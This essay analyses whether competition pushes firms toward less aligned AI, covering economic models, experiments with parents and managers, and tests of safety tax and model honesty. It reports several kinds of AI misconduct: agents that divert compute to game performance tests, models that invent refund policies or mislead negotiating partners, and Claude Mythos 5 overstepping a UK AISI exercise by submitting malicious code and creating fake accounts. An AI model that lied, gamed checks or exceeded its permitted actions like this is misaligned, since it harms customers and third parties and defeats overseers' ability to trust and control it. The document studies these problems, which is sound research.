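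The policy results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also depend on the number of competitors. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when the market is above the critical size, but with few competitors it can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms. A firm that can credibly commit to going slowly may induce its rivals to slow down too, which would give companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation that binds all of them. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

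One idea from these models also applies to firms that adopt AI, which is that a firm takes less account of a shared loss when it has more rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) develops this idea for such firms, although the harm it considers is lost jobs. Little else carries over directly, because a vending operator isn't competing for a prize that ends the contest, and nobody would want to reduce the number of law firms to make AI safer.

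In one economic model, N identical firms each choose how much of their work to automate with AI. A firm saves money on every worker it replaces. But workers spend part of their wages on the industry's products, so each layoff also reduces the industry's sales, and the firm responsible bears only 1/N of that loss. If the saving is greater than the firm's share of the loss, the firm automates until the cost of fitting AI into one more task equals the difference.

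With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values, replacing a worker who costs 100 with AI that costs 30 saves the firm 70 but costs the industry 35 in sales. Each firm considers only its own share of the lost sales, which is the full 35 for a monopolist, 7 for one of five firms, and almost nothing for one of thousands. Firms in a very competitive industry therefore automate twice as much as they would if they could agree on a common rate. Each firm would benefit from such an agreement but would benefit more by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax equal to the loss a firm ignores would reduce automation to the level that is best for the firms together. A universal basic income would not change the incentive to automate, and retraining would reduce the problem without eliminating it.

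In terms of the two-firm example, extra rivals reduce the share of the harm that each firm bears itself and make a lead more valuable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find something like the second effect when they allow AI to raise output. Each firm expects to take customers from the others by automating more, but these gains cancel out when all of them do it. Better AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them all.

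The 1/N share applies to misconduct that damages a whole industry. If AI agents invented so many bids that suppliers stopped trusting any vending operator, each operator would bear only a fraction of the damage it caused, and the fraction would be smaller in a larger industry. The 1/N share doesn't apply when a customer never gets a refund, because a monopolist could ignore that customer just as easily.

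### Agents that divert their owners' computing power

Pinter models firms that have already installed AI agents and use them in ordinary production, which makes his model the closest of these to the adopter's problem. An agent can divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test so that it appears to have solved a problem. The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from this task. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

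An agent that diverts anything does so up to the point where

m × R = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Here b is the capacity the agent diverts, and R is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work. m is the fraction of profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a possible loss that hits the whole economy. ψ is the weight the agent's objective puts on the score, and b₀ controls how quickly extra diversion stops adding to the score. The left-hand side is what the agent gives up by diverting one more unit, and the right-hand side is what it gains. If the left-hand side is larger even when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing, even though its objective is misaligned.

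Market prices limit diversion through their effect on R. Suppose the agents at every software company start to divert more capacity from useful work. Engineers and useful AI complement each other, so companies with less useful AI want fewer engineers, and wages fall. Cheaper engineers make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which raises R, and the agents return some capacity to useful work. This requires no monitoring, but it relies on profit being part of the agents' objective. A change in wages would not affect an agent whose only objective was the score.

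Shared risk works against this by lowering m. As diversion across the economy makes the common loss more likely, each firm can expect to keep less of its profit. Pinter assumes that the loss destroys income but does not affect the score, since an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if the software earns nothing next year. A lower m therefore makes useful work less attractive compared with the score, and agents divert more. If the loss reduced income and the score in the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

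Because the two forces vary in strength, the same economy can reach very different equilibria. In one of Pinter's numerical illustrations, agents divert either about 3% or about 87% of their capacity. He also finds an equilibrium at about 35%, but small errors in agents' expectations would move the economy away from it. His formula puts the chance of the common loss at about 14% in the good outcome and 99% in the bad one. In the bad outcome, useful AI is so scarce that one more unit would add about five times as much to profit before the loss as in the good outcome, but the firm can expect to keep only about 2% of it. The agents have the same objective in both outcomes and differ only in how much diversion they expect from everyone else's agents.

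Owners in the model can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that doesn't do what the firm needs. More verification reduces diversion, but Pinter finds that firms may buy either too much or too little of it. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner gets less from verification than it expected. Without the shared risk, firms would therefore buy slightly too much. With it, verification also makes the common loss less likely, which benefits others too, and that benefit may or may not be large enough to reverse the result. Pinter is more definite that moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification could keep useful output about the same, reduce diversion and leave people better off.

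Pinter's results on AI capacity are mixed. In an economy with one industry, firms generally install too much of it in the good outcome, because each ignores its own effect on wages and on the shared risk. A second industry can change this. If makers of consumer devices install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and software agents go back to useful work. In his two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it is applied to one industry and worse off if it is applied to the other. A regulator would need to know which industry to charge, and Pinter warns that the rates would require precise calibration.

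There is currently very little data for calibration, and the figures Pinter offers as plausible come from AI models. He put questions about 10,000 imaginary software firms to four models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that there is only one equilibrium. At these values, shared risk adds almost nothing to diversion. But, as Pinter points out, the models themselves supplied the low starting level of diversion. Two of the 36 scenarios they also proposed imply loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The answers are best read as a check on how the equations behave with moderate inputs, not as evidence of how often agents divert capacity, especially since the respondents are systems of the kind in question.

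In Pinter's model, firms choose how much AI to install, but not which AI. He leaves competition between providers to future work, and suggests that a firm's ability to leave a provider whose AI diverts more could be a further source of discipline. He does consider the case where many firms hand control of their agents to one provider, which is close to how adopters buy AI now. A provider that coordinates many agents gives more weight to the shared risk, because it affects all of its clients. It also considers that useful work raises the wages its clients pay, which makes diversion more attractive. Either effect can be larger.

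### Choosing among several misaligned models

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study the choice that Pinter leaves out, and they give the best theoretical case for thinking that competition can help. Their user has to take a decision and can consult several AI models, each of which has useful information and an objective of its own. None of them needs to share the user's aims. What the user needs is for some weighted average of their objectives to come close to her own:

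u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c

where u is her payoff from each possible decision, the Us are the payoffs of the models' providers, the ws are weights that can't be negative, and c is a constant. Mathematicians describe this by saying that u lies near the convex hull of the Us.

Their example is a doctor who chooses between two drugs and consults a model sponsored by each drug's maker. Company A's model counts the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 1 if the doctor prescribes drug A, and company B's model does the same for drug B. Neither model is well aligned with the doctor. But the average of the two is the patient's benefit plus ½ whichever drug she picks. Because that bonus is the same for both drugs, it can't influence the choice, so the average is perfectly aligned with the doctor.

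Collina and colleagues prove that under this condition a user can do about as well as with a single perfectly aligned model. The result holds for a user who consults every model and could learn the best decision from an aligned one. With somewhat weaker requirements, it also holds for a less calculating user who reports her beliefs truthfully and sometimes makes mistakes. In the version closest to an adopter's situation, the user evaluates each model, chooses the one that would serve her best, and uses only that one. This version needs the fewest assumptions, because it holds however the useful information is divided between her and the models.

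Suppose the doctor ends up with a model that serves her badly. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs rises and falls with hers, so at least one provider would gain if she got perfect advice. That provider can bring this about on its own by offering a perfectly helpful model, which she would then choose. Because that provider has a reason to change its model, the original situation can't be an equilibrium.

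They also tested whether the condition is realistic. They gave a language model a hand-written prompt to stand in for a person and generated 100 rewordings of it to stand in for imperfect AI models. The model then judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under each prompt. The best weighted mixture of the rewordings matched the original prompt's judgments substantially better than any single rewording did. The same held for film ratings, and for opinion polls, where existing models' answers were compared with real people's. In simulations where providers competed to have a user choose their model as her only one, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

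The rewordings are a favourable test because they scatter around the original prompt and their errors tend to average out. The polling data is more convincing because nobody designed the models to surround those people's opinions. But commercial models may share a bias. If both drug companies' models overstated the effects of drugs compared with exercise, every weighted average of them would too. The result depends on variety among models, and a market in which all providers train for the same tests may produce many models with little variety.

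The user also has to judge the AI models correctly. The version where she picks one assumes she knows how well each would serve her across all the cases she will meet. A firm that tries a model for a month learns how quickly it closes tickets, but it may learn nothing about rare misconduct or what the model does when nobody checks. In that case, providers have no reason to compete on either.

Competition serves the user, which is the most important limit for adopters. A vending operator who loses nothing when a supplier believes an invented bid may want a model that invents bids, and competing providers will supply one. The theorem protects the patient in the drug example only because the doctor wants to treat patients well. Liability is therefore more useful than it appears in a model with a single provider. If the operator had to pay for the harm to suppliers, that harm would reduce the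 operator's own payoff, and providers would compete to avoid it.

### Selection among agents

Collina and colleagues take the providers' objectives as given, and Pinter does the same with his agents. Two other economic papers let objectives change over time. As Pinter describes them, Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats AI as software that spreads itself under natural selection, while Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies whether alignment with human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents. In both, selection acts on the agents' objectives. A fall in wages might lead one of Pinter's agents to do more useful work without changing its objective. Under selection, agents with that objective could become more or less common, and prices that improve behaviour today might have little effect on which agents exist in ten years.

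When firms buy AI, they do much of the selection among models, because a model spreads when more firms deploy it. If firms choose models only by results on their own tasks, selection favours whatever improves those results, including misconduct that the firms don't notice or don't pay for. Selection works against misconduct when firms can see it and it costs them money.

How quickly this happens depends on the size of the performance gap. Suppose an aligned model has nine times as many deployments as a less aligned one, but deployments of the less aligned model grow 10% faster each quarter. The less aligned model catches up after about 23 quarters, or nearly six years. If its deployments grow only 1% faster, catching up takes about 55 years. Providers replace their models long before that. With a small gap, selection would therefore have to act mainly through providers' decisions about what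 to train next, which they can make for reasons other than last year's sales.

Whether economic models of competition reach optimistic or pessimistic conclusions depends mostly on a few assumptions about adopters and the products available to them. Competition between providers favors alignment when buyers bear the harm from misaligned systems and can detect it, and works against alignment when they do neither. Similarity between AI systems is harmful in Choi and colleagues' model because it makes arriving first more valuable to a developer, and in Collina and colleagues' model because it leaves users without an alternative that has different flaws.

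The reward for beating a rival is harder to deal with, because the user Collina and colleagues describe has no rivals. Suppose she runs one of the two firms in the earlier example, where each firm bears all of the harm and still prefers the capable model because falling behind would be worse. Her payoff now includes her lead over the other firm. Providers competing for the two firms' business would try to give each a lead over the other. Each firm would get the model it wanted, but both would be worse off than if neither had been able to buy it.

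## Experiments with people

In the two-firm example, each firm runs the capable model because it would lose customers if it fell behind, even though it pays for all the harm. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experimental test of this behaviour. The researchers asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for an AI subscription for schoolwork, and varied how many other teenagers already used AI.

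A parent who buys a teenager an AI subscription is in much the same position as a firm that bears the full harm from its own AI. If relying on AI leaves the teenager worse at reasoning, the family bears most of the loss. So when a parent fears this and buys the subscription anyway, the reason isn't that the harm falls on people outside the family.

### What parents would pay

In the main experiment of *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, a 2025 working paper by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 993 American parents bid for a $60, three-month subscription to Claude Pro, a paid plan for Anthropic's models. Each parent named the most they would pay, and a computer then drew a random sum of money. Parents who bid more than that sum got the subscription, and the others got the money. Bidding honestly was therefore the best strategy. A parent who valued the subscription at $25 but bid $40 might get it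 instead of $35 in cash, which they would have preferred. Only one parent in a hundred actually received the subscription or the money. Half of those who started could not correctly answer a question about how the bidding worked, and they were not allowed to continue.

Each parent made four bids, one each for the cases where 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Only the bid for the case closest to reality would count. By parents' own reports, AI use was above 70% in every region in the data except South Dakota, so the 80% bid was almost always the one that counted. The parents didn't know this and considered all four cases quite likely.

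Before bidding, every parent read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they use it. About half also read about a field experiment with high school students who had access to GPT. The students' quantitative reasoning scores fell by nearly 20% when they later took a test without it.

Average bids rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use by other teenagers, so they were about $11, or more than 60%, higher when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. The warning lowered parents' estimates of AI's effect on test scores by about 16 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations, relative to parents who hadn't read it. But it lowered their bids by only 36 cents on average, which could easily be chance. It had a much larger effect on whether they wanted AI banned for all students. Of the parents who read the warning, 57% said they would prefer that no student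 was allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others. Many of these parents, like Schelling's hockey players, wanted a rule against something they were willing to pay for.

Warnings can still affect demand. In a follow-up, Bursztyn and colleagues added a summary of a policy report which concluded that the risks of AI in education might outweigh the benefits. The summary lowered the average bid, although bids still rose with other teenagers' use. One finding about maths scores may have been too little to change a purchase.

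Parents who see four rising percentages side by side may also guess that the researchers expect rising bids, so another version showed each of 186 parents only one case. Bids averaged $17.98 at 20% use and $26.02 at 80%. This increase of about 45% was smaller than in the main experiment but still substantial.

The rise in bids fits a competition in which parents think falling behind hurts more than pulling ahead helps. In the simplest version of the two-firm example, switching to the capable model is worth the same whatever the rival does, so demand wouldn't depend on other people's choices. When falling behind hurts more, there are two stable outcomes, and in one of them everybody holds back. In a later experiment, most parents also said they wouldn't let their child use AI if the child's classmates didn't. Bursztyn and colleagues liken the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but many of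 these parents may find it easier to escape than a true prisoner's dilemma, because they would hold back if they expected others to.

### Pressure or recommendation

A parent might also pay more for a popular product because its popularity suggests that it works, which economists call social learning. If social learning explained the rising bids, parents who heard that AI was widespread should think better of it and be less supportive of a ban.

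Bursztyn and colleagues ran two experiments on whether parents' views of AI depend on how many teenagers use it. They first asked 200 parents to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI, and support for a ban was about the same in both groups. They then told 674 parents that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, taking both figures from their earlier surveys. Parents who were told the higher figure rated the quality of Claude Pro 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups also did not differ significantly in their support for a ban or in how important they considered AI literacy and quantitative reasoning.

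These results make social learning unlikely to be the main explanation, but they don't rule it out. The second test shifted parents' estimates of AI use by only 15 percentage points, whereas the lowest and highest cases in the bidding were 60 points apart. An effect on perceived quality could be too small to detect after a 15-point shift but still matter after a 60-point one.

Parents' own explanations give some evidence of social pressure. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 458 parents why they let their teenager use AI even though they would prefer that no student could. About 20% mentioned falling behind, the most common reason. Other parents said they had no control over their child's use of AI, or that their child used it only outside schoolwork or under supervision. The researchers regard 20% as a lower bound because people often leave motives out of short written answers.

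One follow-up comes closer to a choice between a safer product and a riskier one. It asked 202 parents about Khanmigo, a tutoring system that guides students through problems, and Photomath, an app that solves them. Bids for both rose by similar amounts as more teenagers used them, but 56% of parents would ban maths solvers and 39% would ban the tutor. However, the parents valued each product separately. They did not have to decide whether to buy the tutor when the neighbours' children were using the solver, which is the decision that would reveal an alignment tax. A parent may feel pressure to buy some kind of AI without feeling pressure to buy the riskier kind.

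### From parents to firms

Bursztyn and colleagues think firms face similar pressure, and that fear of falling behind could lead them to invest in unprofitable AI. But a parent can decide alone in a minute, while a large company may need its lawyers and security staff to approve a purchase. Its board can also dismiss a manager after a scandal, and its customers can buy elsewhere after a bad experience. All of this makes the company bear more of the harm its AI does.

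The same institutions can also add to the pressure. A board may ask why a competitor has AI agents and the company doesn't. Lawyers look for harm that somebody could sue over, which may not include a lie that a supplier never discovers. Most parents also care more about their children than most companies care about their suppliers. It is therefore hard to predict whether firms would respond to competitors more or less than parents do.

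In *Innovation without borders*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues tested whether firms respond to their competitors' investment in AI. At the end of 2025 they surveyed about 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries, most of which underestimated how many similar firms had invested in AI. Half of the firms then learned the true figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy. The informed firms planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% for the rest. Firms raised their own planned share by 0.57 points for each additional percentage point of domestic competitors they expected to invest in AI. Expectations about foreign competitors had no significant effect.

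Fear of falling behind would explain why only domestic competitors mattered. It would also explain why the effect was stronger in less concentrated markets, since a monopolist can learn from other firms but has no competitor to fall behind. But a firm can also learn more from domestic firms about whether AI works under local conditions, and Baumann and colleagues treat their evidence for competition as only suggestive.

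An experiment with around 3,000 Italian firms had a different result. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) also told half of their firms how many competitors had adopted advanced technologies. This raised the share planning to use robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI, although the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The effects were, if anything, somewhat larger in concentrated markets, which suggests that firms were at least partly learning from their competitors. Both experiments measured what firms planned to do, and neither measured which AI they would choose.

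*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* describes an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some of them watched a video about AI displacing workers, which reduced their intention to adopt AI and to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The researchers did not vary what competitors were doing or how safe the AI was.

There appears to be no published experiment in which managers choose between a safer AI model and a more capable one while researchers vary what the managers' competitors use. Researchers could adapt the parents' experiment fairly easily by telling managers how many competitors use the more capable model, asking them to bid for each model, and testing whether the difference between the bids grows with that number.

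### Mice, surgery and scruples

A manager might also refuse to use a dishonest model on principle, even if refusing cost the firm money. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether competition weakens such scruples. In the best-known experiment, in 2012, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn a choice between €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. When people decided alone, 46% took the money. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 76%, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

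Falk suggested that markets give people excuses. In the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), he gives the example "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." Szech adds that when the goods had no moral significance, people made much the same choices alone as in a market. A vending operator could use Falk's example to excuse running a model that invents bids, and the excuse might be true. If a competitor would take over the same suppliers and lie to them in the same way, refusing the model would protect hardly anyone.

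Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. In their view, somebody who accepts or refuses a fixed €10 is in a typical market situation, like a shopper deciding whether to pay extra for fair-trade chocolate, while two people haggling over €20 are not. They also pointed out that about 46% of the mice died when people decided alone and 48% when they bargained, which is hardly a difference. Falk and Szech argued that the bargaining figure should instead be compared with 21%, the chance that two people who would each accept €10 happen to meet. Breyer and Weimann replied that a trade doesn't require two such people, because somebody who wants €15 can also make a deal with somebody who will take €5.

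They also noted that people who decided alone did so once, while the bargainers played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of repetition from that of bargaining. Their participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. These are the shares of participants who were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

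| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Bargaining** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of bargaining, and repeating that comparison gives almost the same gap. But bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was equal. Part of the effect of repetition comes from the researchers' use of the lowest price each person accepted in any round, since ten rounds give people ten chances to accept a lower price. If each person's median price is used instead, the share after ten rounds is about 57% with or without bargaining, still higher than after one decision. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one generous choice as permission for a selfish one later. If so, a manager who reconsiders the choice of model with every new release may be more likely to give in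 than one who chooses once.

Bartling and colleagues leave open that markets can weaken morals, and they point to earlier work by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* The experiment in that paper is closer to the situation of firms. Sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that did less harm. In Switzerland, many sellers and buyers kept choosing the less harmful product, and buyers paid extra for it. More competition among sellers didn't generally change this. In China, the harmful product was significantly more common, although participants there showed as much concern for others as the Swiss did when choosing outside the market. In both countries, buyers showed less concern than people making a comparable choice alone. Competition therefore didn't eliminate the less harmful product in this experiment, provided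 enough buyers were willing to pay for it.

### Forty-five designs for one question

Disputes like the one about the mice are hard to settle because each experiment defines competition and morality differently. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments at random. Averaged over all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.086 standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who is competing would behave less morally than a randomly chosen person who isn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

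Results varied between designs by more than chance would explain. When the organisers analysed all the data in the same way, seven designs showed a harmful effect at the usual 5% threshold, two showed a beneficial one and 36 showed neither. The true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten designs, so one more experiment would settle very little.

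Even the small average may overstate the effect. The half of the designs that the teams rated best showed no significant effect. In four designs, people dropped out at different rates depending on whether they were competing, and excluding those designs shrinks the average effect to −0.066. The stakes were also very low, with sessions of no more than 15 minutes and average bonuses of at most £1.70.

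An experiment resembles the choice of an AI model more closely if misconduct helps people win. One team paid people 10p for each puzzle they said they had solved, and competitors got another 70p if they reported more than a stranger did. Lying helped them win, as an invented bid might help a vending operator. Another team held a contest with a £10 prize and then measured how much of a separate 50p people gave to charity. The donation had no effect on who won. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that competition did more damage when misconduct helped people win, though they had too few designs to detect a moderate difference.

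This is fairly good evidence that competition has little effect on people's scruples in general. But a competitive trap can form even if scruples stay the same. Take the two-firm example with a performance gap of 5 and harm of 10, of which the firm bears 40%. Suppose the manager would also give up 3 to avoid harming outsiders. Without a rival, the capable model gains the firm 5, which is less than the 4 it bears in harm plus the 3 the manager would sacrifice, so the manager keeps the aligned model. With a rival, and each point of lead worth 2, the capable model gains the firm 15, so the same manager buys it.

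## Tests of AI models: do capability and alignment come apart?

Competition pushes a firm towards a less aligned model only if that model performs better, as it did in the two-firm example. Researchers have looked for such a performance gap by training a model to be safer and measuring how much performance it loses, and by comparing the models that providers sell.

### What safety training costs

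*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. Firms choosing between finished products can rarely make this before-and-after comparison. Researchers can also start from a finished model, as in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which alters the parameters of four large open models to disable their tendency to refuse requests while leaving most of their abilities intact. This method can measure how much the tendency to refuse reduces a model's capability, but not the effect of honesty.

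Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the best-known measurements in *Safety Tax*. They took s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, which puts a short stock thought before each refusal, and SafeChain, which puts a long chain of reasoning there instead. They then tested the model on mathematics and science questions, and on 1,000 harmful questions that weren't in the training data.

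| | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reasoning training** | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| **After reasoning training** | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| **With SafeChain added** | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| **With DirectRefusal added** | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The tax was therefore about 7 points with SafeChain and 31 with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training, but it also made the model much safer, so the two figures are not for the same gain in safety. Some of the drops are also based on few questions. One of the three reasoning tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there means three more wrong answers.

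The same data had quite different effects on other models. SafeChain lowered the score of a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by only one point on a test of graduate-level science, perhaps because a related model had written the SafeChain examples. It also improved safety less, reducing harmful answers from 51% to 42%. It lowered the score of a third model, LIMO, by eight points without improving its safety. Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable for this sequence of training. Their sequence is simplified, though, and a provider whose safety training lowered scores by 31 points would presumably try something else before releasing the model.

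Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, suggests making such figures comparable by fixing a safety target and measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching it. Canale's own experiments measure effort instead, using the formula

B = a × N^α

where B is the effort needed to reach the target, N is the size of the model, and a and α are constants that differ between risks. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model does. For one family of small models, the computing power needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with an α of 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Among Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, α was about zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it was 0.89 and too uncertain to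 separate from 1.

This result is encouraging about what Leike called the development tax, which adopters pay only through prices. Canale doesn't claim that the result holds for the largest commercial models, and the burden grew faster towards the top of the range he tested. He also cites earlier work in which training on human ratings reduced the abilities of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models of 13 and 52 billion on some tests.

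Researchers have also found ways to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, so learning to reason doesn't have to make a model as unsafe as it made s1.1-32B. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and don't justify assuming that safety must reduce usefulness.

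### From benchmark points to business value

A firm can't convert these points into money at any fixed rate. A vending operator whose model has become worse at competition mathematics may lose nothing, because answering complaints doesn't require it. But a small loss can also have a large effect. If an agent has to get 20 steps in a row right to finish a job, a drop in its accuracy on each step from 99% to 98% reduces the share of jobs it finishes from 82% to 67%. If an employee already checks each step, the loss is only a few minutes of extra work.

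The published measurements suggest that the performance gap is often small and that providers can influence it, but hardly any of them cover a firm's own tasks.

### Advice that won't bend

Safety training can also make a model less willing to recommend what a manager wants. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or stop and find the source. In each dilemma, one option fits the values that providers train for and the other favours profit or efficiency, though Park considers both defensible. He asked each model for a recommendation 50 times with no further context, and 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, from competitors and from a looming bankruptcy.

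Park counted a reversal when a model switched from mostly recommending the safer option to mostly recommending the other one. Llama 3.1 8B reversed in 67% of cases before it was trained to be an assistant and in 9% afterwards. Among commercial models, GPT-5 mini reversed in 25% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in under 2%.

He explains the rigidity with a measure of how far a model's behaviour has to move. If a model recommends the safer option with probability p when nobody is pressing it, the smallest shift that makes it indifferent is

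−½ ln(4p(1 − p))

This is zero when p is 50%, 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. Park assumes that a provider's training limits such shifts and that an adopter can't exceed the limit by rewriting its prompts.

However, the untrained Llama chose the safer option only 58% of the time on average in the dilemmas that counted, so a slight push was enough to change its recommendation. That looks more like choosing almost at random than like useful flexibility. A food company whose model still recommends stopping production when bankruptcy looms has not lost any performance either, although it may have lost a model that would agree with the company. The loss of performance is clearer in another of Park's examples, in which the law requires a firm to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, but the model's training against discrimination prevents it from endorsing them.

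The commercial models also differed most in dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. Neither reversed in any dilemma about honesty or physical safety. An adopter that bears little of the harm to third parties can therefore choose a model that gives that harm little weight.

### Capable models that rarely lie

A firm choosing between finished products may not face a trade-off between capability and alignment. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents whose employers prefer not to pay customers what they owe. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to her card, and the agent can deny it by inventing a policy about opened packages. The test, KnownLieBench, first checks that the model knows what the customer is owed. It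 then pressures the model to save the company money, without telling it to lie.

GPT-5.5 never lied in the cases that counted, and Claude Opus 4.8 lied at most once in 64. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of those cases, about as often as the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the most capable models in the test were therefore also the most honest, and a firm that chose one of them for its ability would have got the honesty without a trade-off.

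But a model that is honest with customers may not be honest with everybody. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model bargain over groceries, sometimes with only one side knowing the other's limit price. Another model rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. GPT-5.5 averaged about 1.2, which means it usually misled its opponent, as did the other four models tested. A firm could reasonably conclude from KnownLieBench that GPT-5.5 is safe to use with customers, but it would be wrong to assume the same about suppliers.

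The misleading statements gave no advantage, at least in this setting. The better-informed side got only 28–42% of the gains from trade, largely because the other side opened with more aggressive offers. Each model played against itself, though, so the experiment can't show whether a less honest model would beat a more honest one.

*Toolflation* (2026) compares models as sellers in a market for software tools, where they rewrite their tools' descriptions and AI buyers choose from the descriptions alone. All the sellers had the same neutral instruction, information and incentive, but the amount by which their claims exceeded their own evidence varied about tenfold between models. An adopter's choice of model therefore matters a great deal to the people the adopter's agents deal with.

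### Newer models against older ones

Tests don't show a consistent trend in honesty from one generation of models to the next. A steady decline would make buying the latest release increasingly harmful. On KnownLieBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9–16% of cases, depending on how much the customer trusted it at the start, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36–39%. DeepSeek's rate rose from 41–44% with V3.2 to 52–54% with V4-Pro. In Andon Labs' tests of Anthropic's models, deceptive tactics largely disappeared with Opus 4.8 but returned with the later Fable 5.

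The most serious failure in recent testing involved Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and that the test ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's public models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 such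 actions the institute recorded across all the models.

Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 in a simulated version of a cybersecurity incident, though still at concerning rates. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. In October UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often described the situation as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

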